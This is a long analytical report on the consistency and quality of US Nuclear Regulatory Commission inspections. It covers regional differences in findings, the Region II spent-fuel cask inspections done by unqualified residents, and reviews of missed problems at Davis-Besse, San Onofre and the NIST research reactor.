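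NRC officials suggested several reasons why plants in the West might have had more problems or closer scrutiny. GAO's checks did not support most of them. Region IV spent somewhat more hours on each reactor than Region II, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Officials expected older reactors to produce more findings, but Region IV's reactors were younger, averaging 28 years against 33 in Region II. In 36 of the 48 quarters that GAO examined, Region II also had more reactors under the extra oversight that follows poor performance.

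Fleet ownership is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A company that runs several plants can apply a lesson from one to all the others, and nearly all of Region II's reactors belonged to fleets, compared with a quarter of Region IV's. But fleet ownership doesn't explain why Region III recorded a third more low-level findings per reactor than Region I, since Region III had a larger share of its reactors in fleets. GAO lacked the data to test whether maintenance quality explained the gap between regions. The resident inspectors at one plant with many findings blamed managers who had put off maintenance for years to save money, so some of the gap may well reflect real differences between plants.

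The escalated findings suggest that much of the difference between regions was not due to plant condition. If western plants had been in far worse condition, they should also have had far more serious problems, but Regions II and IV recorded almost the same number of escalated findings per reactor. Region III stands out, mainly because of its Severity Level III violations. Headquarters helps assess escalated findings and must approve enforcement action, which ought to make the regions more alike. But serious faults are also harder to overlook, so the similarity between Regions II and IV is still evidence against a large difference in plant condition. It doesn't show whether Region IV's inspectors noticed more small problems or wrote up more of the ones they noticed.

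Inspectors had wide discretion over what they recorded. They choose which activities to examine, decide whether a problem is a performance deficiency and, with regional staff, decide whether it is more than minor. NRC officials told GAO that the agency had defined a performance deficiency broadly to leave room for judgement. Regions could also combine related issues into one finding or report them separately, which changes the count even when inspectors saw the same things. Some officials, including resident inspectors in Region IV, thought that their region pursued low-level findings more aggressively and that some branch chiefs interpreted the criteria differently. A difference in recording could explain the whole gap. If both regions detected the same share of deficiencies, but Region II recorded 35 percent of what it detected and Region IV recorded 80 percent, Region IV would have 2.3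 times as many findings per hour.

Judgement also mattered in diagnosing causes. The NRC assigns a "cross-cutting aspect" to a finding that reflects a wider weakness, such as poor human performance. Region II did this for 50 percent of its findings and Region IV for 66 percent. Several findings with the same aspect can lead the NRC to declare a substantive cross-cutting issue, which brings further oversight. Over the period, 39 percent of the plants in Region II had such an issue, compared with 94 percent in Region III. Managers who had worked in more than one region told GAO that the differences could lead plants to spend limited resources on matters of very low risk.

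The NRC agreed in its formal reply (2013) to analyse the causes. GAO later recorded that the agency ran a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions identified performance deficiencies and judged their significance using the official guidance. The design suited the purpose because everyone had the same cases, so differences in plant condition or in where inspectors chose to look could not affect the answers. But like the qualification boards, the exercise tested how staff judged a problem and not whether they would notice one.

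The NRC published the resulting report, *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences*, in January 2015 and gave its main conclusions the same day in a blog post, *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight*. The NRC concluded that the regions applied some of the guidance differently and that the guidance on very minor issues needed clarifying. The agency put a lot of effort into training but did not always share the results widely, so training may have varied from region to region. Staff found no connection between the regional differences and inspectors' experience. Experience could still make a large difference to what individual inspectors detect. If every region had a similar mix of new and veteran inspectors, that difference would not explain any of the gap between regions.

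The differences had also lasted a long time. In 2006 an internal review led by Region IV found that each region followed the guidance but had its own culture, and that the regions differed in what they judged to be more than minor. The NRC responded with extra training but made no key changes to its procedures. Region IV then recorded the most low-level findings of any region in every year from 2007 to 2012. From 2009 the regions lent each other inspectors, sent branch chiefs on visits and held quarterly video calls about difficult cases, but the gap narrowed only after the NRC introduced clearer guidance and training in 2015. Two episodes are limited evidence, and much else changed in those years, but they suggest that giving inspectors a clear rule makes their judgments more consistent than training them on a vague one. In its 2026 review the NRC added that the training had been given only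 once and its effect was fading as inspectors left, and that staff surveys and evaluations had continued to raise the same concern until 2023.

On this evidence, the qualification programme was weak at standardising what inspectors record. Findings per hour differed more than twofold between regions despite a shared set of journals, courses and boards, though some of that gap may have reflected real differences between plants. This is not very surprising, because supervisors and boards in each region decided when a candidate was ready, and a new inspector then worked for years under a branch chief who had views about what counted as minor. The gap might have been wider without a common programme, but all four regions had one, so there is no comparison. GAO did not measure detection, so these findings don't show that the programme failed to standardise it.

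The NRC required independent audits to check whether its judgements of significance were repeatable. In 2016 the trade newsletter RadWaste Monitor described an inspector-general report that found staff and managers leading this work who were unfamiliar with the requirement. Some who knew of it could not say who had carried out the audits, or confirm that anyone had. The NRC replied that its staff had always performed them.

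### The count of findings since the 1980s

The number of findings has fallen substantially. In the 1980s GAO reported that the NRC had found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. That count came from a different inspection system, so it is only loosely comparable with later figures. Under the present system, GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) counted more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005. About 97 percent were Green, and 98 were more serious. The regional totals for 2000 to 2012 come to about 830 low-level findings a year, or nearly 13 for each of the 65 plant sites.

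According to Uselding, the NRC issued 428 Green, 13 White and 2 Yellow findings from January to late October 2015. About 60 sites were operating, so they averaged roughly seven Green findings each in those ten months, and probably between eight and nine over the full year. Green findings kept falling until 2020 and rose again after 2021.

Part of the fall in findings is surely real. NRC staff found that emergency reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as they were from 2000 to 2005. Accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that appreciably raise the risk of an accident, fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Neither measure depends much on what inspectors record. Findings above Green have averaged 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than before, but this partly reflects new thresholds for security findings and plant modifications that make any given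 failure less dangerous, so the same broken pump may get a lower colour today.

Green findings are the least reliable guide to the trend. Besides the 2015 training, the NRC names two changes that may have affected their number, a 2017 revision of its rules on imposing new requirements on existing plants and a major 2019 rewrite of its examples of minor issues. NRC staff therefore gave Green findings less weight than shutdowns and precursors when they argued that plants had improved.

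They relied on findings more heavily when deciding which inspections to cut. For each procedure, they considered the number of findings, findings per hour of inspection, safety significance and inspectors' opinions. The resident inspectors' procedures that they proposed to eliminate had generally turned up few performance issues. A low yield does not prove that the equipment is sound, since inspectors may be bad at finding its faults. The staff proposed to eliminate the flood protection procedure mainly because it overlapped with two others, which will take over its contents, so inspectors should still look at flood seals. But flood seals are an example of equipment on which inspectors can find nothing for years before a Yellow finding.

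Figures for 2025 and 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones. From July 2025 the NRC told its regions to carry out the minimum number of checks in each procedure, rather than aim for an average number as before. Then the government shutdown interrupted inspections, and Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, rated completion of the baseline inspection programme red. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections that year and made 64 findings, or about two for every five inspections. Of these findings, 57 were Green, none was higher, and the other seven were cited by severity level.

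New screening criteria took effect in May 2026, so counts of findings from before and after that date are, again, not directly comparable. The law firm Morgan Lewis tells plant operators in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that screening now uses numerical thresholds and set questions early on, to make decisions more consistent. NRC staff say in *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* that they tried to balance predictability against detecting declining performance early. If the new criteria work, inspectors in different regions will treat the same problem more alike, so a difference between their counts will be better evidence of a difference in what they notice. But there will also be fewer findings, which makes any such difference harder to tell from chance.

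## Unqualified and qualified inspectors at the same spent fuel storage sites

For nine years, one NRC region let resident inspectors without the right certificate inspect the loading of spent fuel casks. In 2021, qualified inspectors took over. Because the plants stayed the same, this is the most direct comparison in the nuclear evidence between qualified and unqualified inspectors. The qualified inspectors found problems that the residents had apparently missed. But they also checked more and almost certainly took much longer, so the case is better evidence for the value of thorough inspections than for the value of certificates.

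After leaving a reactor, fuel first spends years in a deep pool of water. As the pools fill, plant operators move older fuel into dry casks, which are steel cylinders surrounded by more steel or concrete. They do this in batches called loading campaigns. Workers load the fuel into a canister, weld or bolt the canister shut, and take it to a concrete pad outside. A cask may stand there for 20 to 60 years and must still be retrievable at the end, so a loading mistake can last for decades.

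### Before there was a certificate

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Safety* (2011) found no agency-wide training programme for storage inspectors. Inspectors usually qualified under one of four programmes: those for reactor inspectors, storage and transport specialists, and decommissioning inspectors, and Region I's own programme. None of these programmes required classroom training in concrete, heavy-lift cranes or welding inspection, although some inspectors had taken courses in these subjects and the NRC could lend them experts.

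In Region II, resident inspectors did the routine storage inspections, while the other regions sent regional inspectors. The auditors telephoned 64 residents at the country's 45 reactor sites with fuel in dry storage. About 77 percent said they had received no training in storage, and another 22 percent said they had received only very generic training. Seventy percent said they had no hours set aside for storage inspections. One said everything he knew about storage came from the operator of the plant he inspected. The auditors did not give separate figures for Region II, where the lack of training mattered most.

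The OIG warned that inspections might overlook discrepancies. The closest it came to an example was in inspectors' accounts of what they did on site. Inspectors in one region thought it acceptable to walk around the edge of the pad, while inspectors elsewhere said they had to go onto it to check the casks' cooling vents, which birds and squirrels sometimes block with nests. An inspector who stays off the pad could easily miss a nest, but the auditors reported no case of this. The difference seems to have been a regional habit, and a shared training course might or might not have changed it.

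The auditors also used 110 storage inspection reports to work out how often inspectors visited, which varied from once a year to once in almost six years, but did not use them to compare what inspectors with different training had found. The NRC had no significant problems at storage sites at the time, so the OIG was warning about a risk.

The agency agreed with the audit, and by October 2011 its manual had a certificate for storage inspectors.

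### Region II carries on with residents

Region II had 16 plants with storage sites. Its one qualified inspector covered each plant's first loading campaign, and resident inspectors covered the later ones. The OIG's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Region II's Inspections* (2023) examined this practice for the years 2012 to 2020. Every resident the investigators interviewed about these inspections said they had not held the storage qualification.

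Region II had tried to fix this in January 2013 by changing its own instructions to require that residents be qualified in the area they inspected. It also drafted a letter that a division director could sign to credit a resident's earlier experience and training, but nobody finished or used it. The region's senior managers knew that they were not following NRC policy but believed that they met its intent. Several officials at headquarters did not know that the residents lacked the qualification.

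If the region had finished the letter, some of the same resident inspectors might have counted as qualified without knowing anything more. The records would then not have contained the comparison, even though the inspections would have been the same.

The residents also spent little time on the work. The inspection procedure estimated 100 hours for a repeat loading campaign.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
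| Loading campaigns | 14 | 12 |
| Casks moved to storage | 59 | 64 |
| Hours that residents charged | 231 | 273 |
| Hours per campaign | 16.5 | 22.8 |
| Share of the 100-hour estimate, as the OIG states it | 15% | 20% |
| Share calculated from the hours and campaigns | 16.5% | 23% |

The OIG's percentages are slightly lower than its own figures imply, but the shortfall is large either way. The NRC's executive director for operations, who heads its staff, noted that individual inspections had taken 68 to 94 percent less time than estimated. That means each took about 6 to 32 hours.

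A short inspection is not necessarily a bad one. The NRC's manual describes its estimates of inspection time as a planning tool and warns against using them to judge an inspector or a region. Headquarters officials expected some variation, such as when an inspector was experienced or could take credit for other inspections. But a Region II official who had done this work told the investigators that the inspections before 2021 "were purely a walkdown of the pad". Another had been the only resident inspector at the plant during a campaign, with a reactor to inspect as well, and felt there was too little time to do the job properly. An official in another region said that storage inspections there usually took more than 100 hours, including about 80 spent watching the operator's work.

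### The working group of 2019 and 2020

In June 2019 the NRC set up a working group, with members from all four regions and headquarters, to improve storage inspections. One member complained that Region II was using unqualified resident inspectors and departing from the inspection procedure. The headquarters office in charge of storage passed the complaint to the OIG, which opened its inquiry partly in response.

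*Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Assessment and Recommendations* (Pearson, 2020) reports that the group concluded the inspection programme was effective, based on risk studies, its members' expertise and 30 years of inspection history. The memorandum does not compare qualified and unqualified inspectors. According to the OIG, the group had found the existing policies effective. If so, its conclusion provides little evidence about Region II, which was not following those policies.

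The group did test one factor against inspection results, the time between routine inspections. NRC rules allowed either two or three years, and the group found no more violations after three years than after two. If faults build up until someone finds them, the longer gap should produce about 50% more violations. The lack of an increase could mean that faults were rare or that operators were fixing them. It could also mean that many inspections were too shallow to find much, however long the gap. Region II had more than a fifth of the country's 74 storage sites, and its results were presumably in the data. The memorandum also does not give the number of inspections at each interval, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

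The group called the programme effective but still recommended that only qualified people inspect storage sites. It proposed a "partial qualification" for reactor inspectors who would inspect only routine loading and monitoring. They would take courses, study alone and practise on the job, concentrating on fuel selection, heavy loads, welding and canister drying. This was a sensible compromise because it covered what their reactor training had left out without making them start again.

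The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed in 2018 that the NRC stop inspecting storage sites altogether, and later argued that resident inspectors should do the routine inspections. Some NRC staff thought that operating experience and the low estimated risk justified further cuts in inspection hours and inspector training. In January 2020 RadWaste Monitor reported that Region II had backed an 88 percent cut in storage inspection effort, while the generally accepted proposal was a 47 percent cut. An 88 percent cut would have brought the official programme close to the amount of inspection the region was already doing.

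The risk argument has some merit, because casks have no moving parts to fail and the risk studies estimated a very low chance of a fatal cancer among the public. If almost nothing can go badly wrong, better inspectors cannot prevent much harm. This affects how much detection is worth, but it is not evidence about whether qualified inspectors detect more.

### What the qualified inspectors found

The NRC started its new inspection programme on 1 January 2021. Nobody in Region II began training for the storage certificate until 2022, so four qualified inspectors from headquarters and one from Region I did most of the region's inspections. Over two years, qualified inspectors carried out 16 inspections of repeat loading and recorded six violations, all of low significance. They also noted at least 12 minor violations or observations.

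| Problem | Rules breached |
|---|---|
| Tests of forced-air cooling units did not include the flow rates that the design assumed | Storage |
| The operator did not justify its view that boiling water around a canister required no change to the cask's NRC certificate | Storage |
| The operator lacked proper acceptance criteria for the casks' route and a hoist, and had not verified that its crane tests were adequate | Reactor |
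| Site procedures left out the maximum height for lifting a cask | Reactor |
| The operator changed a procedure without evaluating whether moving casks could now damage buried safety equipment | Reactor |
| A maintenance procedure for the spent fuel crane left out acceptance criteria | Reactor |

The six violations came from five inspection reports, so about 11 of the 16 inspections probably produced none. The minor items included fuel debris in a cask, the calibration of monitors, and emergency instructions that were not specific to the casks on site. At one plant, the operator had no controls to confirm that the concrete pad was strong enough.

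The OIG argued that inspectors could have found many of these problems earlier, and one NRC official told it that most had existed before 2021. NRC staff partly disagreed in their *Staff Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry* (2023). According to the summary in the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), the staff found that three of the six violations came from recent design changes that resident inspectors could not have inspected. The other three were older. The official may have been counting the minor items too, which would reconcile the two accounts.

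So the case contains three documented violations that probably existed when residents did the earlier inspections, along with an unknown number of minor ones. The three older violations show that Region II's earlier inspections missed things, provided that an inspector following the procedure could have found them. An inspector probably could have, since all six violations concern missing criteria, tests or evaluations, which can be found by comparing the plant's documents with the design.

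The minor items are harder to use as evidence. The OIG took its list from an internal NRC document, not from inspection reports. Resident inspectors may have pointed out similar small problems for years, and had operators fix them, without leaving a record the OIG could count.

The OIG cited the recent violations as evidence of the value of qualified inspectors who follow NRC policy. But several other things also changed besides the inspectors' qualifications and their adherence to policy.

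### Everything changed at once

| | 2012–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The plant's own residents, with reactor certificates | Mostly five visitors with storage certificates |
| Hours | 16.5 per campaign in 2018 and 22.8 in 2019 | No figure in the inquiry; the new programme planned for an average of 96 per site |
| Areas covered | One, or "possibly" more | All five |
| Procedure | The old one | A revised one |
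| OIG interest | None in this practice until the complaint | An investigation under way |

The five areas are welding, cranes, radiation protection, quality assurance and fuel selection. Suppose that faults are spread evenly among them and that a resident covers only one. A resident who detected every fault in that area would find only a fifth of the total. A visitor who covered all five and detected only 60 percent of the faults would find three times as many as the resident, despite being worse at detecting faults within a given area.

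The difference in hours alone could also explain the result. If the 16 inspections in 2021 and 2022 took the planned 96 hours each, the visitors spent 1,536 hours and recorded one violation per 256 hours. The residents charged 504 hours in 2018 and 2019. At the visitors' rate, they would have recorded about two violations in that time, with about a one-in-seven chance of recording none. The OIG did not say how many they recorded, but even zero would be weak evidence that the residents found less per hour than the visitors.

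The new NRC procedure may also have helped, since it would make any inspector more thorough, qualified or not. One resident inspector told the OIG that the old procedure was too general to guide an inspector without extra training and research. The new one sets minimum samples, so an inspector present during loading must check the fuel records for at least one whole cask.

The visitors were also new to the sites and had no reactor to look after. A resident who sees the same cranes and managers every week may stop questioning them, though a resident also knows the plant far better than someone visiting for a few days. Four of the five visitors came from the headquarters office that had passed on the complaint about Region II, so they may have looked harder there than elsewhere, or written up problems they would otherwise have left as observations.

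The OIG described a similar case at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. Between April 2017 and April 2022, NRC inspectors sampled the fuel oil system of its emergency diesel generators more than ten times without recording a violation. After the OIG began to investigate, they issued two Green findings, both related to an incident in June 2021. The OIG did not report any retraining of the inspectors in the meantime. Scrutiny can apparently raise the number of findings without changing inspectors' qualifications.

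### Time and knowledge

The interviews give the best reason to think that training mattered as well as time. Some residents were uneasy about their first few storage inspections, mainly because they did not know enough. One described "a steep learning curve". NRC officials explained that a reactor certificate does not prepare someone for storage rules. A storage inspector must understand how the plant's licence, the cask's certificate and the safety analysis fit together, and when an operator may change a cask or its use without asking the NRC.

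The boiling-water violation is a good example. Operators may make some changes without approval if they first evaluate them and record why approval isn't needed. An inspector who did not know this rule could watch the whole operation and read the paperwork without noticing that the justification was missing. When Region II reviewed its own inspections in 2021, cask design changes seemed to be one of the areas that needed more attention.

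However, four of the six violations were of reactor rules, which residents already knew. Three of those four fell under a single design control requirement that applies throughout a nuclear plant. A storage course might have taught residents to look at cask routes and lifting heights, and their ordinary training would then have let them recognize the violations. But a resident with 100 hours and a list of areas to cover might have found the same problems without the course.

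Two residents said they felt proficient after a few inspections, and they may have been right, although people who feel proficient can still miss things. But Region II's 16 plants had only 26 campaigns in 2018 and 2019, or about 0.8 per plant each year, so a resident who inspected every campaign at one plant would have needed nearly four years to complete three. The five visitors could each have completed three in two years in Region II alone, and they also inspected elsewhere. Some of the apparent effect of certification may therefore come from specialising.

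The effects of time and knowledge are also hard to separate in principle. An inspector who does not know what to check will finish quickly. If training makes inspectors take longer because they see more to check, comparing only inspections of equal length would hide some of the benefit of training. In Region II, though, managers had given resident inspectors this work on top of their reactor duties, and at least one wanted more time and could not get it. Training would have made little difference for that inspector unless someone else had taken over some of the reactor duties.

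In their reply, NRC staff accepted that the residents did not meet the qualification rules, but argued that their training in reactor operations or health physics was enough to recognise a problem and pass it to a qualified storage inspector. The NRC could have tested this by counting how often residents had done so, but the OIG's summary of the reply mentions no such case. The region also had only one qualified inspector to pass problems to when the OIG examined it.

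The staff decided no further corrective action was necessary, because all the violations were of very low safety significance and a review of all four regions had found nothing that affected safety. The OIG objected that the staff had mostly described the new programme and had not fully explained why inspections at a fifth of the planned length were acceptable. It added that hundreds of casks loaded between 2012 and 2020 still hadn't been adequately inspected. Both sides agreed that there was no immediate danger.

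### Findings in the other regions

The OIG did not provide a count of Region II's own storage findings before 2021, which would help most. If residents had been recording three violations a year, the six in 2021 and 2022 would show no improvement. The testimony makes that unlikely, but the inquiry's evidence does not rule it out.

The other regions offer a partial check. The NRC's *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Operating Experience Report FY2022* lists 46 inspections of companies that store fuel and 10 of companies that hold certificates for cask designs in the year to September 2022. The agency made 26 findings, and adding up the categories gives 15 for the storage companies. Six of those 15 concerned tornado protection while casks are being moved, which the NRC was dealing with as a national issue.

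That leaves nine ordinary findings. The NRC names the rules involved but does not divide the findings by region. Three breached the reactor rule on design control, one the reactor rule on procedures, one the storage rule on testing and one the storage rule on design changes. Region II's six violations breached the same rules in the same numbers, so they are probably the same findings. The match is uncertain because two of the six come from a report whose document number dates it to November 2022, after the fiscal year ended.

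If they are the same, Region II produced two-thirds of the ordinary findings with less than a quarter of the sites. It had perhaps eight of the 46 inspections that year, and the other 38 or so produced only three findings. Every region was supposed to be using qualified inspectors by 2022, so the inspectors' qualifications at the time cannot explain such a gap. Either Region II's sites had more problems or its inspectors were looking harder.

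Under the first possibility, nine years of brief inspections would have left a backlog of faults for the first thorough inspections to find. This supports the OIG's view that the earlier inspections missed things. But a backlog can explain at most three of the six violations, because the other three came from recent design changes, according to the NRC staff. Without those three, Region II and the rest of the country have three findings each. Region II's rate is still higher, but one or two findings either way would change the comparison substantially.

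The tornado findings, however, suggest that qualified inspectors can all overlook the same problem until somebody draws attention to it. Three of the six findings were at plants in Region II (Robinson, Surry and Farley). The others were at Limerick, Dresden and South Texas, one in each of the other regions, where resident inspectors had not usually inspected storage. The plants had probably been moving casks in much the same way for some time, but findings of this kind increased in the year the NRC issued guidance on how to handle them.

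The pandemic complicates any comparison that starts in 2021. Many storage inspections in fiscal 2021 were partly remote, and a few were entirely remote. NRC staff noted that inspectors recorded fewer problems with procedures and testing that year, which inspectors normally find by watching work, and more problems with design, which they find in documents. The staff warned against reading much into such small numbers. Still, Region II's first qualified inspectors may have missed some problems that they would have seen in person, in which case the 2021 results understate their ability to find them.

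### How to separate the certificate from the rest

Region II's practice created something close to an experiment. The NRC introduced a certificate in 2011, and Region II failed to adopt it until 2021. The other three regions were expected to adopt it, and the OIG did not criticize them. Researchers could count the findings in the public inspection reports and compare how the number changed in Region II and in the other regions over the same years. The new procedure and the pandemic affected all four regions, so subtracting the change in the other three would remove most of the effect of both.

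This still would not separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of the hours, because both changed in Region II in the same year. To separate them, researchers would need residents who spent 100 hours on a campaign, or qualified specialists who spent 20. The records for 2012 to 2020 may contain a few of each. Findings per hour would be a fairer measure than findings per inspection, though the first hours of an inspection may well produce more findings than the last.

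The second round of inspections should also help show whether the first was clearing a backlog of old faults. If it was, findings should fall even though the inspectors are just as good. If findings stay high, the faults are new ones, and the residents may have missed less than the OIG thought. NRC staff described the 16 inspections as covering 16 sites, which suggests one per site, so with three years between inspections the second round would fall mostly in 2024 and 2025.

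The cleanest test would compare what the same resident finds before and after partial qualification. A Region II resident who takes the course can inspect the same plant as before, with the same knowledge of its people and equipment. If the NRC kept the hours constant and the resident found more, training or practice would probably be the reason. The NRC will soon have more such residents, because it plans to give residents a part in storage inspections while cutting inspection hours overall. Unless it protects the time for storage work, it could end up with residents who hold the certificate but still have only 20 hours.

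## Problems that inspectors missed and the causes that reviews named

Reviewers have examined why inspectors did not notice serious problems earlier at three power plants (Davis-Besse, San Onofre and Diablo Canyon) and several research reactors. They mostly blamed gaps in specific knowledge, too little time, work that inspectors never watched, and warning signs that nobody followed up. There is no good evidence that a missing certificate was the cause in any of these cases.

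### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped. Acid had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held it in place, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the job, was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, notes that the cavity was found by chance.

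The acid came from the reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Water that leaks through a crack turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals do little damage, but acid solution dissolved steel at around four inches a year in tests that imitated a leaking nozzle.

The NRC set up a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. Its September 2002 report, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, concluded that by spring 2000 the resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the information they needed. They knew that the reactor had been leaking for years, that the plant could not find the source, and that filters in the radiation monitors kept clogging, at one point so often that staff changed one every day. The material in the filters included iron oxide, which meant that steel was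 corroding somewhere. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leak, but mostly described it and the plant's plans without judging how serious it was.

The best chance to find the damage came in spring 2000, when the plant was shut down for refueling. The senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the lid but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. He later recalled white crystals and no sign of a large amount. One of the plant's reports at the time described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits and included photographs, but he was not sure which report he had read. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid, captioned "as Shown to Resident Inspector" during that shutdown.

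Other inspectors also missed chances to find the problem. One observed tests on the lid in the same week that the plant filmed heavy deposits there, but did not remember seeing any. In 2001 a team choosing which of the plant's problem reports to examine saw a one-line summary of the boric acid report and did not select it. The plant made the problem harder to detect by announcing in its newsletter that workers had cleaned the lid, when a video showed large deposits still in place.

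The NRC task force looked at training, certification and staffing separately. Every inspector it interviewed reported having no training in boric acid corrosion or in the type of cracking that caused the leak, and the Chapter 1245 qualification programme covered neither. Two resident inspectors had arrived at the plant before they were certified for reactor operations. Both qualified later, but the task force did not give the dates. One of them, the senior resident in 2000, had already been promoted to that post when he heard about the deposits, so he had probably qualified by then.

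Regional managers told the task force that they had sent uncertified inspectors because the posts would otherwise have stayed empty for longer. Even so, Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector from about November 1998 to October 1999. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. A senior engineering post in the regional office was also vacant during the 2000 shutdown. Davis-Besse had a good reputation, and the regional office was concentrating on plants that looked worse.

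The shortage of inspectors probably explains why nobody investigated the leak properly in 1999. It explains less about what happened in 2000, when the senior resident knew about the deposits and only had to mention them. He said nothing because he thought they were unimportant and trusted the plant to deal with them, having reviewed its boric acid programme favourably the year before.

Training might have changed his mind, depending on what the course taught. At the time, the NRC and the industry believed that deposits on the lid would be dry and therefore fairly harmless. Some people in the agency knew of the tests showing rapid corrosion, but most staff did not. A course written in 1999 could easily have taught inspectors not to worry about the deposits. The NRC had also had an inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion since 1991, but it was optional, and inspectors used it at only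 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it in September 2001, six months before the discovery.

The OIG carried out its own inquiry into the 2000 shutdown. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) accepted for the NRC staff that oversight had to improve, and noted that the OIG's points overlapped with the task force's. According to Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the staff called the agency's work during the shutdown an "institutional failure". This description seems fairer than blaming one inspector, since his managers also knew about the leak and never told him to pursue it.

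### San Onofre

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California closed in 2013 because of faulty new steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make the steam that drives the turbines. The owner, Southern California Edison, had installed them in the plant's two working reactors only a few years earlier. One began to leak in 2012, and the generators in both reactors turned out to be wearing prematurely. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the NRC blamed vibration caused by design changes.

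Edison had replaced the steam generators without asking the NRC to amend the plant's licence. A rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators make some changes this way, and it resembles the rule on cask changes that caused problems in Region II. An NRC team inspected the replacement in 2009. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) that the team had missed an opportunity to notice the design changes.

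Some of the 2009 team were still learning how to judge whether a replacement this large needed a fresh safety review, according to a news story on the OIG's inquiry reposted by Copswiki. Many NRC experts also wanted better training and guidance. In statements from the inquiry collected in a blog post, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), the team leader described herself as mainly an administrative coordinator and did not see herself as the authority on the team. She recalled no specific training on the rule and said each region interpreted the inspection procedures differently.

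These accounts differ on whether there was any training, though they could both be true if the trainees were learning on the job. Either way, incomplete training is a more plausible cause at San Onofre than in the other cases. The evidence is weaker because we don't know who on the team examined the steam generators. If a fully trained inspector reviewed the design changes and saw nothing wrong, the trainees' inexperience hardly matters.

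A better inspection also might not have prevented the failure. The inspectors would have had to conclude that Edison needed a licence amendment, and the NRC's licence reviewers would then have had to spot the vibration problem. Utility Dive reports that a former NRC deputy administrator told the OIG the reviewers might have found it. If each step had an even chance of success, a better inspection would have had a one-in-four chance of preventing the failure.

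The NRC considered the OIG's criticisms in its own lessons-learned review and concluded that the rule was suitable for replacing large components such as steam generators (NRC, 2015). But it was also clarifying its guidance and preparing more staff training on reviewing such changes. That conclusion does not settle whether inspectors properly checked Edison's use of the rule.

### Research reactors

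The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs a research reactor in Maryland. On 4 January 2021, its operators finished refuelling without properly latching one of the 30 fuel elements. Over the following weeks the element shifted as the cooling pumps started and stopped. When the operators restarted the reactor on 3 February, the element got too little cooling water and partly melted. Six staff had radioactive contamination on their bodies or clothes, and the reactor stayed shut for more than two years. The radiation dose to the public was less than 0.5 percent of the annual limit.

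The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) found that NRC inspectors had already reviewed records of the same problem. In the refuelling logs they reviewed between 2016 and 2020, operators had noted partly latched elements four times and had recorded more than ten uses of a "universal tool", which they needed when an element was only partly latched. The inspectors reported no problems with fuel movements. One NRC official told the inquiry that they may have "missed" the comments, and another said they had not followed them up.

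The inspectors also reviewed the refuelling procedure three years in a row without objecting, although it required operators to line up a tool with a mark that did not exist. One official said the procedure had seemed reasonable on paper, and thought an inspector could have discovered the problem only by watching the job or talking to the people who did it.

No inspector had watched a latch check in the five years before the accident. Inspectors visited for a week twice a year, and the operators refuelled about eight times a year. If refuelling had fallen at random, a five-day visit would have coincided with it about 11 percent of the time, and the chance of missing it on all ten visits would have been roughly one in three. The inspectors could therefore have missed every latch check by chance if they scheduled their visits without asking when refuelling would take place. The OIG found that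 this was more or less how they scheduled them.

The missing mark was a lasting fault, so an inspector with the procedure in hand might well have noticed it on a single visit during any refuelling. NIST's investigators later watched video of the latch checks and saw operators turning the tool the wrong way. An inspector would have needed to know the equipment well to notice that.

The OIG found little direct observation at the other large research reactors either. It reported that inspectors watched about 5 percent of fuel movements, but this figure comes from a table covering four reactors over five years, which shows that inspectors watched fuel being moved at one reactor in one year. One of the four, at the University of Missouri, moves fuel about once a week, so the true share was probably well under 1 percent. Inspectors do not need to see every movement, but three research reactor inspectors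 said they had never seen one at a large reactor.

The inspectors had little time. The NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for 30 research reactors, and each inspector covered 6 to 13 sites. The procedure for fuel movements contained six requirements and budgeted four hours, but a refuelling at NIST took about 12 hours. An official called the budget "totally inadequate" for a reactor that complicated. The OIG did not suggest that the NIST inspectors lacked certificates. Its 2024 audit of the programme found gaps in refresher training records but does not show that these inspectors were uncertified.

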